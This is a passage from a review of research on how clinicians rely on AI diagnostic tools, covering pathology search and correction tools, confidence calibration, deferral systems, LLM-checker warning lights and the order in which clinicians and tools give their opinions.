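|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Capability of the system | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Benevolence of the system | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Would continue to use it | 2.7 | 5.6 |

(Capability and benevolence are two parts of a common measure of trust. Benevolence is roughly how far the system seems to serve the user's interests.)

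All 12 pathologists preferred SMILY to the conventional version. With SMILY, they adjusted the query and usually stayed on the first page of results, whereas with the conventional version they clicked through two or three more pages. Each adjustment took a median of 15 seconds with a slider and 86 seconds with examples. Examples took longer partly because the pathologists had to choose them and then judge whether the results had improved.

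Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions (p = 0.55), but with only 36 diagnoses for each, the study was too small to show that they were equally accurate. If SMILY had lowered accuracy from 70% to 55%, a comparison of that size would have detected the drop only about a quarter of the time. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that finding subtle differences would take a full clinical trial. Accuracy was also hard to score because the study used contested images, as it was for the doubtful knee X-rays.

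### Finding out who made the mistake

When a search returned something unexpected, pathologists wondered whether the algorithm was wrong or had detected something they had missed. One participant kept getting images of PIN, an abnormality of the cells lining the prostate's glands, and began to question their own reading.

Some participants used the refinement tools to investigate strange results. They guessed which part of the image had caused them, cropped it out and searched again. If the PIN images disappear after the pathologist removes a particular gland, that gland probably produced the match. If they remain, something else in the tissue is producing it, and the pathologist has good reason to look at the tissue again.

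This test can show which part of the image the algorithm was responding to, but not whether it was right to respond. The PIN images will disappear whether the gland that the pathologist crops out contains PIN or is harmless and was misread. A pathologist who takes their disappearance as proof of an error will therefore dismiss a correct warning if the gland does contain PIN. The test is useful only if the pathologist then examines the removed gland, which is a much smaller task than searching the whole image.

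Over time, some participants began cropping images before they searched, to remove areas they expected to cause trouble. This saves time if the area is irrelevant, but it prevents the search from revealing anything they have overlooked there.

Participants also formed theories about how the algorithm worked. One thought that a large benign gland filling a quarter of the image was distorting the results. Another suspected that the system was meant to imitate the human brain. Cropping the image could test the first theory but could not confirm the second. The researchers did not check how many of the theories were correct, or how often participants were right about whether they or the algorithm had made the mistake.

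### Searching for agreement

Refinement can make a pathologist's first guess look better supported than it is. In the constructed example, a pathologist who suspects grade 4 and moves the slider towards fused glands raises the number of grade 4 images from 7 to 12. A colleague who suspects grade 3 in the same patient and moves the slider the other way raises the number of grade 3 images from 8 to 13. Both increases result from moving the slider and provide no new evidence about the tissue.

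Some participants did treat such changes as evidence, and felt reassured when each round of refinement produced more images with the diagnosis they had in mind. Others said the changing results could also show them they were on the wrong path, and one worried about putting too much of their own interpretation into the search. Cai and colleagues recognise the risk of confirmation bias and suggest that the software could point out refinements the user hasn't tried, or alert them when evidence for another diagnosis increases. SMILY could already group results by diagnosis, so a pathologist could compare the closest grade 3 images with the closest grade 4 images without moving the slider.

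The increase in trust is also hard to interpret. Both versions used the same kind of similarity search, yet participants rated the one with controls as much more capable. They may have been right, since the controls helped them find more useful images. But Cai and colleagues cite research in which people believed a control was improving their results when it wasn't. If pathologists trust the tool more but are no better at spotting its errors, they may accept more bad matches.

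An experiment could separate the two by planting misleading matches in half of the searches, giving only some pathologists the refinement tools, and counting how often each group gave up a correct diagnosis or recognised a bad match. The SMILY study did not do this, so it is much stronger evidence that pathologists like being able to question an algorithm than that questioning it protects them from its errors.

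### Correcting a tool that marks tumours

A pathologist can also inspect a tool by correcting it. *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes Impetus, a tool the team built to look for breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Impetus draws boxes around the two largest areas that look unusual and colours a map by the estimated chance of tumour. When a pathologist labels an area as normal or tumour, the software retrains itself and updates the map. Eight pathology staff, with between 1 and 43 years of experience, each used it to examine 12 slides.

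When the map was wrong, participants usually ignored it and made the diagnosis by eye, which was quicker, although the researchers had expected them to correct it. Almost all the labels they added were for areas the software had already boxed, and some participants asked whether they needed to add any. They could not see whether a correction had improved the tool.

Like SMILY's users, they made up their own explanations for odd results. One noticed that the software seemed to pick out fat. All of them understood the general explanation that the boxes marked visual outliers, but it didn't cover why a particular box was there. Gu and colleagues recommend letting users click on a box to compare it with areas the software did not select.

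Participants were more careful about negative results than positive ones. They quickly confirmed large tumours Impetus had identified, but when Impetus confidently classified a slide as negative, they tended to examine it anyway. This makes sense because a single area of tumour is enough for a positive diagnosis, whereas a negative one requires checking the whole slide. The researchers suggest that the software show the five most suspicious areas even on slides it classifies as negative. That would help when a tumour had scored just below the threshold, but not when its score was very low. Impetus had trouble with small tumours, which are the ones pathologists most want help finding.

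Gu and colleagues saw no automation bias, but this was an impression from watching eight people. They attribute the lack of bias partly to the tool's obvious imperfections, and a more accurate tool might have made the participants less careful.

### Following a tumour grade back to single cells

The same group's *xPath* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) makes corrections much more immediate. It was designed for grading meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain. The software checks eight criteria from the World Health Organization's guidelines, combines them into a suggested grade, and shows which criterion mattered most. A pathologist can click on that criterion to see a list of the evidence, then click on each item to see the cells on the slide. The grade updates when the pathologist approves or rejects an item.

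A tumour with 4 to 19 dividing cells in ten adjacent microscope fields is at least grade II, and one with 20 or more is grade III. If the software counts 21 and the pathologist rejects three of them as ordinary cells, the count falls to 18, and the grade falls too unless another criterion points to grade III. The pathologist knows why the result changed because the last step is a published rule. The step before it, in which a neural network decides whether a cell is dividing, remains hard to explain, and some participants found its heat maps confusing.

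Corrections mattered most near a grading cut-off. One participant accepted the 19 dividing cells the software had found, found five more by searching the slide, and raised the tumour to grade III.

Twelve pathology professionals graded 17 of 20 cases correctly with xPath and 7 of 12 with an ordinary slide viewer. The difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12, Fisher's exact test). Each person graded one case with the viewer but one to four with xPath, depending on their ability, so stronger participants may have contributed more of the xPath results.

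All three incorrect grades given with xPath were too low. Gu and colleagues blame over-reliance for all three, saying that participants spent most of their effort checking the evidence the software had found, and missed features it had not found. One participant said, "I would forget that I should look at the entire case myself."

A pathologist inspecting a tool's output can reject a false mark with one click, but has nothing to click on when the software has missed something. Participants therefore preferred extra false marks to missed cells, and one said a tool would be easier to trust if it found every candidate and left the rejecting to the pathologist. On a slide with very few dividing cells, though, a long list of false candidates could take longer to review than the slide itself.

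Checking also took time. Participants averaged 7 minutes 13 seconds per case with xPath, 77 seconds more than with the viewer, because they did their usual examination and then reviewed the software's evidence as well. They nevertheless felt that xPath took less effort. (The paper gives an average effort rating of 0.91 on a scale that starts at 1, so the size of that difference is unreliable.)

### Using fewer marks to save time

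*Rapid Assisted Visual Search* (Lindvall and Lundström, 2021) focuses more on speed. It describes a tool that helps pathologists look for cancer in lymph nodes removed during colon cancer surgery, a task that pathologists call easy but tedious. According to Linköping University, the pathologist first sees an overview of the tissue, and the software then points out several suspicious areas. If the pathologist finds no cancer in any of them, the sample counts as cancer-free. The pathologist can ignore the suggestions at any point and examine all the tissue instead.

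Lindvall and Lundström report that, in an evaluation with six pathologists, the tool reduced the time needed while maintaining quality. Most users at first looked at the suggestions but ignored them, then used them more as they gained confidence. Starting this way lets pathologists compare the tool with their own full examination before they depend on it.

The researchers regard the option to ignore the tool as a safeguard, but this safeguard weakens as pathologists stop using it. A pathologist who checks only the suggested areas will miss any tumour outside them. Pathologists who came to trust the tool over the first hundred slides also may not notice if it later becomes less accurate. They might check the tool better by continuing to examine a random sample of slides in full.

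Lindvall and Molin, in *Verification Staircase*, propose a compromise between accepting a result outright and redoing the work. They note that many medical decisions consist of smaller ones, so a specialist can have several ways to act on their trust in a tool's output. For example, a pathologist might accept the tumour areas the software identifies but check its cell count.

### What pathologists want to know before first use

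Several questions in these studies were about the tool in general. A participant using Impetus asked whether to assume that everything outside the boxes was normal. The participant couldn't have learned this by clicking on the boxes, but a sentence of instructions could have explained it.

In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) studied what pathologists want to know when they are first introduced to a diagnostic assistant. They interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. The xPath paper by Gu and colleagues summarises the findings as showing that medical experts need well-defined measurements of what the AI can do, and enough transparency to deal with the subjectivity of diagnosis.

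Pathologists differ in what they count as a dividing cell. One xPath participant counted only those with a characteristic appearance and pointed out that colleagues might use a different threshold. If the people who labelled the training data were less strict, the software would consistently count more dividing cells than this participant. Pathologists who knew about the difference could allow for it, but others might attribute the extra cells to mistakes by the software or by themselves.

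Preparing such information can also help developers. In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues report that writing training materials for a prostate-grading assistant changed the development team's understanding of what users needed. How to introduce clinicians to AI is also a concern outside pathology. In *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students because, they argue, researchers knew too little about how to introduce AI and its explanations to people without a technical background.

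### Newer assistants

Language models have since made it possible to give pathologists more control. *PathAgent* (2025) describes a system that examines a slide in steps, choosing areas to look at and describing what they contain. A pathologist can intervene at any step by selecting a different area, changing the magnification, reviewing a description or adding missing information. With more interventions, the system was more accurate and needed fewer steps.

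That result shows that experts can improve the system, as expected when they supply it with their knowledge. To show that the system also helps the experts, researchers would have to compare its final answers with the diagnoses the same pathologists make alone in the same amount of time.

Evaluations of a model's written reasoning can also miss errors. In *TeamPath* (2025), three pathologists rated reasoning written by an AI assistant and by human experts for completeness, relevance, conciseness, coherence and clarity. Reasoning that supports a wrong diagnosis can score well on all five, so high ratings wouldn't mean that a pathologist could use the reasoning to catch a mistake. *DALPHIN* (2026) compares AI pathology assistants, including PathChat+, with pathologists. The comparison can show which performs better, but not how well a pathologist would do when questioning the assistant.

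Other recent experiments do give pathologists advice, but with less opportunity to test it. In *iSight* (2026), eight pathologists assessed stained tissue, saw the tool's prediction and could then revise their answers.

| Accuracy | Pathologists after advice | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the stain | 70% | 79% |
| Intensity of the stain | 60% | 70% |
| Quantity of stained cells | 56% | 68% |

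The advice improved their accuracy, but they would have done better by accepting all of it. Their agreement with each other also rose, from an average kappa of 0.63 to 0.76. Some increase is likely whenever people receive the same advice, even if it is wrong.

In the largest of these experiments, pathologists could view the algorithm's output but could not probe it by changing the input. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports 3,824 readings by pathologists working either alone or with a probability and a heat map. They performed better and worked faster with the tool. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists assessed 658 cases with and without AI assistance. The SMILY study, by comparison, produced 72 diagnoses.

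Conversational assistants may also be harder to test than SMILY. A pathologist using SMILY can crop out a gland and search again, changing only the image. If the pathologist instead asks an assistant whether it has considered PIN, the wording of the question may change the answer even though the tissue is the same. A pathologist could avoid this by asking the same neutral question about the original image and about a version with the suspicious gland removed.

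## Warning clinicians when advice is likely to be wrong

Few clinicians have time to probe every piece of advice as SMILY's users did, so it would help if a tool flagged the outputs most likely to be wrong. Most such warnings use the tool's *confidence*, its estimate of the probability that its answer is right.

Confidence figures are useful only if they are well calibrated. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are correct. If a tool is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Clinicians can be poorly calibrated too. Physicians using Prof. Valmed in the ALLIANCE trial, for example, were badly overconfident.

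A tool's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without helping clinicians decide which answers to doubt. For example, a tool that is right in 88% of cases is perfectly calibrated if it displays "88%" beside every answer.

To be right as often as possible, clinicians should follow a tool's advice when the tool is more likely than they are to be right about the case at hand. This requires calibrated estimates of both the tool's chance of being right and their own, but a confidence display gives only the tool's.

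### Following only confident advice

In a hypothetical example, a tool gives high-confidence advice in 80 of 100 cases and is right in 95% of them. In the other 20, its confidence is low and it is right in 60%. A clinician who would be right in 75% of the cases in each group without the tool follows the high-confidence advice and ignores the rest.

| | 80 high-confidence cases | 20 low-confidence cases | Total right |
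|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Clinician alone | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Clinician follows only high-confidence advice | 76 | 15 | 91 |
| Same policy, but the clinician is right in only 50% of the low-confidence cases | 76 | 10 | 86 |

The policy beats the tool alone by three cases if the clinician is as good on the tool's hard cases as on the others. If those cases are hard for the clinician too, the policy does harm, because the clinician replaces advice that is right 60% of the time with a judgement that is right 50% of the time. In both situations, the low-confidence label correctly marks advice that is less reliable than usual, but the clinician needs to know whether their own judgement would be more reliable.

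It therefore matters how often clinicians and tools get the same cases wrong. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* compared medical experts' initial diagnoses with those of ConfiDx, a language model trained to recognise and explain diagnostic uncertainty, on 200 cases from patient records. ConfiDx agreed with 10 of the experts' 38 wrong diagnoses and 148 of their 162 correct ones.

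On these figures, the experts were wrong in 28 of the 42 cases where ConfiDx disagreed with them, but in only 10 of the 158 where it agreed, so a disagreement was a good reason to recheck the diagnosis. But ConfiDx could disagree with a wrong diagnosis and still be wrong itself, and using it did not substantially improve the experts' accuracy.

The policy also fails if the tool's confidence is badly calibrated. Suppose the tool from the example is installed at a hospital where its high-confidence advice is right only 70% of the time. A clinician who is right 75% of the time in both groups and follows the high-confidence advice will get 71 of 100 cases right, four fewer than without the tool.

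### Ignoring a low-confidence label

A 2023 experiment on knee injuries shows that a diagnostic tool can mislead clinicians even when the screen displays low confidence. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each read 200 MRI scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, once with the tool and once without, 14 days apart. The researchers had divided the tool's raw scores into nine bands and used 2,273 earlier scans to calculate how often its diagnosis was right in each band. The screen showed this percentage as the tool's confidence, along with a colour, and the researchers warned the clinicians not to depend on low-confidence advice.

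The tool raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, above the tool's own accuracy of about 91%. When the clinicians had been wrong unaided and the tool was right, they switched to the correct answer about 97% of the time. When they had been right and the tool was wrong, they gave up the correct answer about 24% of the time. These 132 cases made up 45.5% of their mistakes with the tool.

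The clinicians did worse with the tool than without it on scans with mid-range scores, where the display gave a confidence of 25%. A diagnosis with a 25% chance of being right is probably wrong, so it makes little sense to show it as the tool's answer. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, who all denied that the tool had misled them.

### Withholding doubtful advice

A tool can also withhold its answer when its confidence falls below a cut-off, a method called *selective prediction*. *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue* applies this method to mental-health screening and measures confidence as the highest probability the software assigns to any answer. A higher cut-off makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. In the 100-case example, withholding the 20 low-confidence answers raises the tool's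 accuracy from 88% to 95% on the cases it still answers. The clinician must then decide the other 20 cases alone, which is an improvement only if the clinician is right in more than 60% of them.

The knee researchers chose their cut-offs by predicting how clinicians would respond. They fitted a statistical model to their experimental results and estimated, for each raw score between 0 and 1, whether the advice was more likely to correct a clinician or to mislead one. The advice was more likely to mislead when the score was between about 0.10 and 0.88, a range that included 16 of the 200 scans.

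| | All advice shown | Advice withheld on 16 scans (projected) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers given up after wrong advice | 132 | 77 | −41.7% |
| Wrong answers corrected by the tool | 833 | 806 | −3.2% |
| All mistakes | 290 | 265 | −8.6% |

The 41.7% reduction in automation bias is a projection, because no clinician read the full set with advice withheld on only some scans. The researchers instead combined each clinician's unaided answers for the 16 scans with their assisted answers for the other 184. They also used the same readings to choose the range and to estimate the benefit, which tends to overstate how well a method will work on new patients.

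Even the projected benefit is only 25 fewer mistakes in 8,000 readings, because the clinicians would lose some useful corrections along with the misleading advice. A rule that withholds only middling scores can't prevent the other 77 negative consultations, which happened on scans where the tool's score was near one end of its range.

The projection also assumes that clinicians who see no advice will act as they would without the tool. They might think the tool found nothing, and could then miss disease, as breast-screening readers did when they overlooked cancers the software hadn't marked. *RAISE* (2023), a proposal for managing AI in radiology, would reduce this risk by sending each withheld case to a suitable specialist with an explanation of why the software gave no advice. It would also have hospitals track how much extra work these cases create.

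Confident mistakes are hardest to prevent when the image contains something the tool was not trained on. *PolypSAM-Open* describes this problem in colonoscopy, where software outlines polyps (small growths on the bowel wall). A standard version of the software rated surgical instruments as more typical of its training images than real polyps, and drew neat outlines around the instruments without indicating any uncertainty. The researchers added a separate measure of how far an image is from the training data, which triggers an alert when the distance is large. The alert is intended to help doctors know when to distrust the outlines, but that does not show that it helps them do so.

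### A traffic light for a language model's advice

Another way to catch confident mistakes is to have other models check the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In their earlier trial in Pakistan, planted errors in a model's advice lowered physicians' reasoning scores by 14 points. Both trials were simulations, and the team posted the new results as a preprint in June 2026.

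Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written vignettes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 if they wished, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of them. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues:

- A figure at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions.
- Each recommendation had its own accuracy rating and a coloured light, both based on the average rating from three language models.

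According to the trial's registry entry, as copied by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at or above the benchmark but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the benchmark is 85% and the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 90% and 40%, the average is 75% and the light is red.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). That interval runs from a gain too small to matter much to one about as large as the loss in the earlier trial. According to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry, the most accurate final diagnosis earned 18 points, while each plausible alternative, relevant finding or suitable next step earned at most one. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the physician's final diagnosis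 was right.

The result is encouraging, but the average covers all six vignettes, so some of the gain may have come from physicians accepting more correct advice. The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues. If physicians did become better at telling good recommendations from bad, the light is the more likely cause, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case. Testing each cue separately would show which one worked.

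The registry entry listed a planned enrolment of 50, but the trial included 72. Researchers who extend a trial after looking at early results are more likely to get a significant result by chance, so the reason for the increase matters.

### When the checking models share the mistake

The light can't warn a physician about an error that the checking models also make. If all three rate a wrong diagnosis at around 95%, the light turns orange, as it would for a good recommendation with the same ratings. If all three rate it at 100%, the light turns green and makes the wrong diagnosis look safer than it would with no light. This false reassurance may strongly influence physicians, since those in the CORA study usually gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one.

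The trial was probably easier for the checking models than ordinary use would be, because the researchers planted the errors in the recommendations and the models had no particular tendency to make the same mistakes. The registry entry lists the planned checkers as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 was also the source of the advice. If GPT-5.1 misdiagnoses a patient in ordinary use, it may well give its own wrong diagnosis a high rating.

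Replacing GPT-5.1 with another company's model might not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers to the same test questions and found that the models often gave the same wrong answer. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so choosing the most accurate models as checkers could make their mistakes less independent.

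Developers could measure how often two models make the same mistake before using one to check the other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong and calculates how often both give the same wrong answer. Suppose at least one model is wrong on 30 of 100 questions and both give the same wrong answer on 12, for a rate of 40%. If the advising model is wrong on 20 of those 30, the checker would repeat 12 of its 20 errors, and a physician would get no warning about that 60%.

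The nudge trial would be more convincing if the researchers repeated it with mistakes ChatGPT had actually made. They could then compare physicians who saw the light with those who didn't, separately for errors the checkers caught and errors the checkers also made.

### Learning when to hand a case to a clinician

Software can also learn from past cases whether the tool or a clinician is more likely to be right. The best-known example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues developed at Google and DeepMind. It uses the diagnostic tool's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the correct diagnosis for each past patient. From these, it learns which scores are grounds to accept the tool's result and which are grounds to *defer*, or hand the case to a clinician.

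An invented set of results shows the principle:

| Tool's score for cancer | Tool right | Clinicians right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 98% | 95% | Accept the tool's result |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 65% | 80% | Defer to a clinician |
| Above 0.7 | 90% | 84% | Accept the tool's result |

This method uses both estimates the clinician needed in the 100-case example. If clinicians were right in only 50% of the tool's low-confidence cases, the software would learn to accept the tool's result in those cases too. However, the software learns about clinicians as a group, so its rule may be wrong for a specialist who is much better or worse than average.

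On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers, and it would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Google DeepMind (2023) described this as a hypothetical medical setting, because the researchers combined decisions that the tool and the clinicians had already made separately. Their calculation doesn't account for how radiologists might change their reading if they received only the cases that were difficult for the tool. They might read these cases more carefully, or assume that each one probably contains something suspicious.

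A deferral system can avoid mistakes by sending nearly every case to a clinician, so the number of cases it defers matters as much as its accuracy. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) trained a system to use its own uncertainty when detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. It deferred 36% of patients, while a similar system without that information deferred 69%. Both had the same F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

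Later studies have applied deferral to other tasks. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading scarring of the liver. Its model was better than radiologists at recognising early scarring but worse at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. By choosing between them, the system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0% on its test sets. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a language model that defers uncertain cases to a clinician and gives the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. These reasons might save time, but they could also influence the clinician in the cases where the model is least reliable.

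The software in *DoC* (2026) follows an emergency conversation and, at each point, either names a diagnosis or defers by waiting for more information. The software and one emergency clinician each diagnosed 60 simulated conversations. After 30% of the conversation, the software was right in 70.0% of cases and the clinician in 61.7%, but by the end the clinician was right in 90.0% and the software in 80.0%. This suggests that early advice could be useful, though the comparison included only one clinician, who worked without the software's help.

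These studies give much better evidence about how accurately software can divide cases than about how clinicians diagnose the cases they receive. To test how clinicians diagnose deferred cases, researchers would have to mix those cases with ordinary ones and randomly assign which clinicians are told why cases were deferred.

Deferral rules also need maintenance. *L2D-Clinical* (2026), which passes difficult medical texts from one model to another, notes that learning such a rule requires cases that both models have judged, and that the rule can become outdated as models improve. When a hospital updates its tool, a rule that worked for the old version may send clinicians the wrong cases.

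### Rare diseases and unbalanced training data

Calibration can also fail when a tool is used in a population with a different mix of diseases. Suppose a tool is well calibrated on training data in which 30% of patients have a disease, and it gives one patient a 50% chance of having it. If only 3% of patients at the hospital have the disease, the same evidence implies a chance of about 7%. A clinician who remembers that the disease is rare may correct for this, but people often give too little weight to how common a disease is, a mistake called *base rate neglect*.

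von Felten and colleagues studied how base rate neglect interacts with *class imbalance*, which means that some diagnoses are much more common than others in a tool's training data. Their 46 participants were members of the public in the UK, recruited online, with an average self-rated medical expertise of 2.85 out of 7. Before they began, the researchers told them that colds were the most common of the three diseases in the study and that dengue was "very rare" in Europe.

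Each participant judged 60 fictitious patients with a tool trained on equal numbers of the three diseases and 60 with a tool trained mostly on dengue. The unbalanced tool was right in 95.0% of its own training cases but only 73.2% of the test cases, so an accuracy figure can mislead when it comes from the wrong mix of patients. To compare the two tools fairly, the researchers selected cases so that half of the advice from each was wrong.

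| | Balanced tool | Unbalanced tool |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 58% | 75% |
| Gave up a correct first answer after wrong advice (100% minus RSR) | 42% | 25% |

With the balanced tool, participants changed their answers somewhat more often when the advice was right than when it was wrong. Wrong advice prompted more changes than right advice when the tool was unbalanced. The researchers suggest that some participants noticed the bias and stopped relying on the tool, even when it was right. But the bias still doubled the odds that participants chose dengue over a cold after seeing the advice. They also became more likely to suspect dengue in their first answers as the session went on, which suggests that they had begun to adopt the tool's bias.

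Participants' good sense may partly explain the low RAIR. The researchers generated equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and drew their test cases from these, so dengue was far more common among the fictitious patients than in Europe. A participant who remembered that dengue was very rare had good reason to reject a dengue diagnosis, but if the fictitious patient had dengue, the study counted the rejection as under-reliance.

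Class imbalance can be much harder to notice than it was in this study. For example, a tool trained at a cancer centre might slightly overestimate risk in every patient at a general clinic. A warning based on the tool's own confidence would not help in that case, because the confidence figures would be wrong for the same reason as the diagnoses.

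## Who reads first and how work is divided

Besides labelling doubtful advice, a hospital can change when clinicians see a tool's advice or which cases they read. In the earlier screening example, 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the tool flags 54 of them along with 497 healthy women. Suppose a radiologist working alone would find 45 of the cancers, including 3 of the 6 that the tool misses. Then 12 cancers would be found only by the tool and 3 only by the radiologist. The table shows what happens to these two groups under five arrangements.

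| Arrangement | The 12 cancers only the tool flags | The 3 cancers only the radiologist would find |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice from the start:** marks are on the screen when the radiologist opens the scan | Found if the radiologist accepts the flag | At risk, because the radiologist may look less carefully where there is no mark |
| **First opinion recorded:** the radiologist decides, sees the marks and may revise | Found if the radiologist reopens a finished decision | Safe unless the radiologist reverses a correct decision |
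| **Silent second reader:** an alert appears only if the radiologist calls a flagged scan normal | Found if the radiologist accepts the alert | Safe, because no alert appears |
| **Triage:** high scores go to two radiologists and the rest to one | Two radiologists look for them | Only one radiologist looks, perhaps knowing that the score is low |
| **Delegation:** the tool clears the lowest scores alone | A radiologist still reads the scan | Lost if the tool clears the scan |

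Each arrangement also brings its own false alarms or misses. If the radiologist would correctly call 480 of the 497 falsely flagged women normal, a silent second reader would interrupt with 480 false alerts and at most 12 true ones. Raising the cut-off would reduce the false alerts, but some of the 12 cancers would then trigger no alert. When the tool clears a scan alone, no radiologist reads it, so the tool can't sway anyone's judgment but no one can correct its mistakes. The deferral software described earlier is one way to choose which cases to delegate.

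### Recording an opinion before the advice

*Cognitive forcing* is an interface step that makes people think before they see or accept advice. The interface may require a provisional answer, show advice only on request, or make the user wait for it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which such steps improved performance and reduced reliance on AI, but also slowed decisions and made people trust the tool less and want to work with it less.

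Fogliato and colleagues tested the effect of giving a provisional answer before seeing a tool's output. They recruited 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet-healthcare company. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. The tool displayed a confidence level for every finding, with a red flag at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, while the other eight answered first and could revise their answers after seeing it. The reference standard counted a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 earlier readers had reported it.

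| | Advice from the start | Provisional answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the tool | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the tool was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the tool was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which radiologists called the advice useful | 36% | 17% |

(*Only findings on which the researchers expected little disagreement between experts.)

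The flag influenced radiologists in addition to the confidence score beside it. Radiologists who saw the advice from the start reported 20% of findings that the tool scored at 55% to 59% and 48% of those it scored at 60% to 65%, a rise of 28 percentage points for a small difference in confidence. The rise was 15 points among radiologists who answered before seeing the advice. Seeing the advice early made little difference to critical findings, which suggests that radiologists checked those more carefully.

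Radiologists who answered first made little use of the tool's advice afterwards. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and revised about 5% of those that conflicted with the tool's. In the table, answering first raised accuracy by four points when the tool was wrong and lowered it by two when the tool was right. At those rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if the tool were wrong more than a third of the time, and across all findings the tool was wrong 6% of the time. But with so few radiologists, both differences could easily be due to chance.

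Answering before seeing the tool's advice may also discourage people from asking for help. When radiologists reported a critical finding that the tool had not flagged, those who had answered first wanted a colleague's opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% for those who had seen the advice from the start.

In most experiments on reliance, participants also answer before seeing the advice. If answering first makes people less willing to change their minds, those experiments underestimate how much advice sways clinicians who see it immediately.

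Both groups of veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the provisional answer did not appear to add time. But individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over a minute to more than six, so a comparison of 11 people with 8 could miss an extra minute per image.

### A physician and a language model in either order

The randomised trial *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 US physicians one hour to work through up to six written cases. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both.

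Some physicians pasted the case into the model and read its analysis before answering. The others first answered using conventional resources, then pasted in the case with their answers, and finally kept or revised those answers.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the model's opinion | 75% | Not reported |
| Model as second opinion | 82% | 688 seconds |
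| Model as first opinion | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Model alone | 87% | Not reported |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference much smaller than ten points. When only final diagnoses and next steps were counted, physicians who saw the model's output first scored 8.9% higher (p = 0.026).

Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, which was not significant either. Six physicians in that group had not followed the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their answers. Excluding these six increased the gap to 92 seconds (p = 0.016), or about 15% more time.

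The trial can't show which order better protects physicians from wrong advice, because the model was usually good and the researchers planted no errors. After the second opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again, since the 75% baseline is based on the same physicians' first answers.

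The order also affected the model. In a sample of 58 cases, its list of possible diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them, and in 3% when it had not. Everett and colleagues call this anchoring by the AI, and it sometimes happened even when they had told the model to disregard the physician's answers. A model influenced by the physician's diagnoses is a poor check on them. Software could avoid this by sending the model only the case and comparing its answers with the physician's afterwards.

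### How the reading list shifts radiologists' thresholds

Triage and delegation also change which cases radiologists see. If the tool in the screening example cleared 6,000 women, 2 of whom had cancer, 58 of the other 4,000 would have cancer. The proportion of women with cancer on the radiologist's list would rise from 0.6% to 1.45%, which might change how the radiologist judges borderline scans.

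*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied an extreme version of this change outside patient care. It used 758 old Swedish screening mammograms, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists, who were not told how common cancer was, shared the reading. Each mammogram got two separate readings, followed by a discussion if either was suspicious. At least six weeks later, they repeated the process with a commercial AI tool.

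| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
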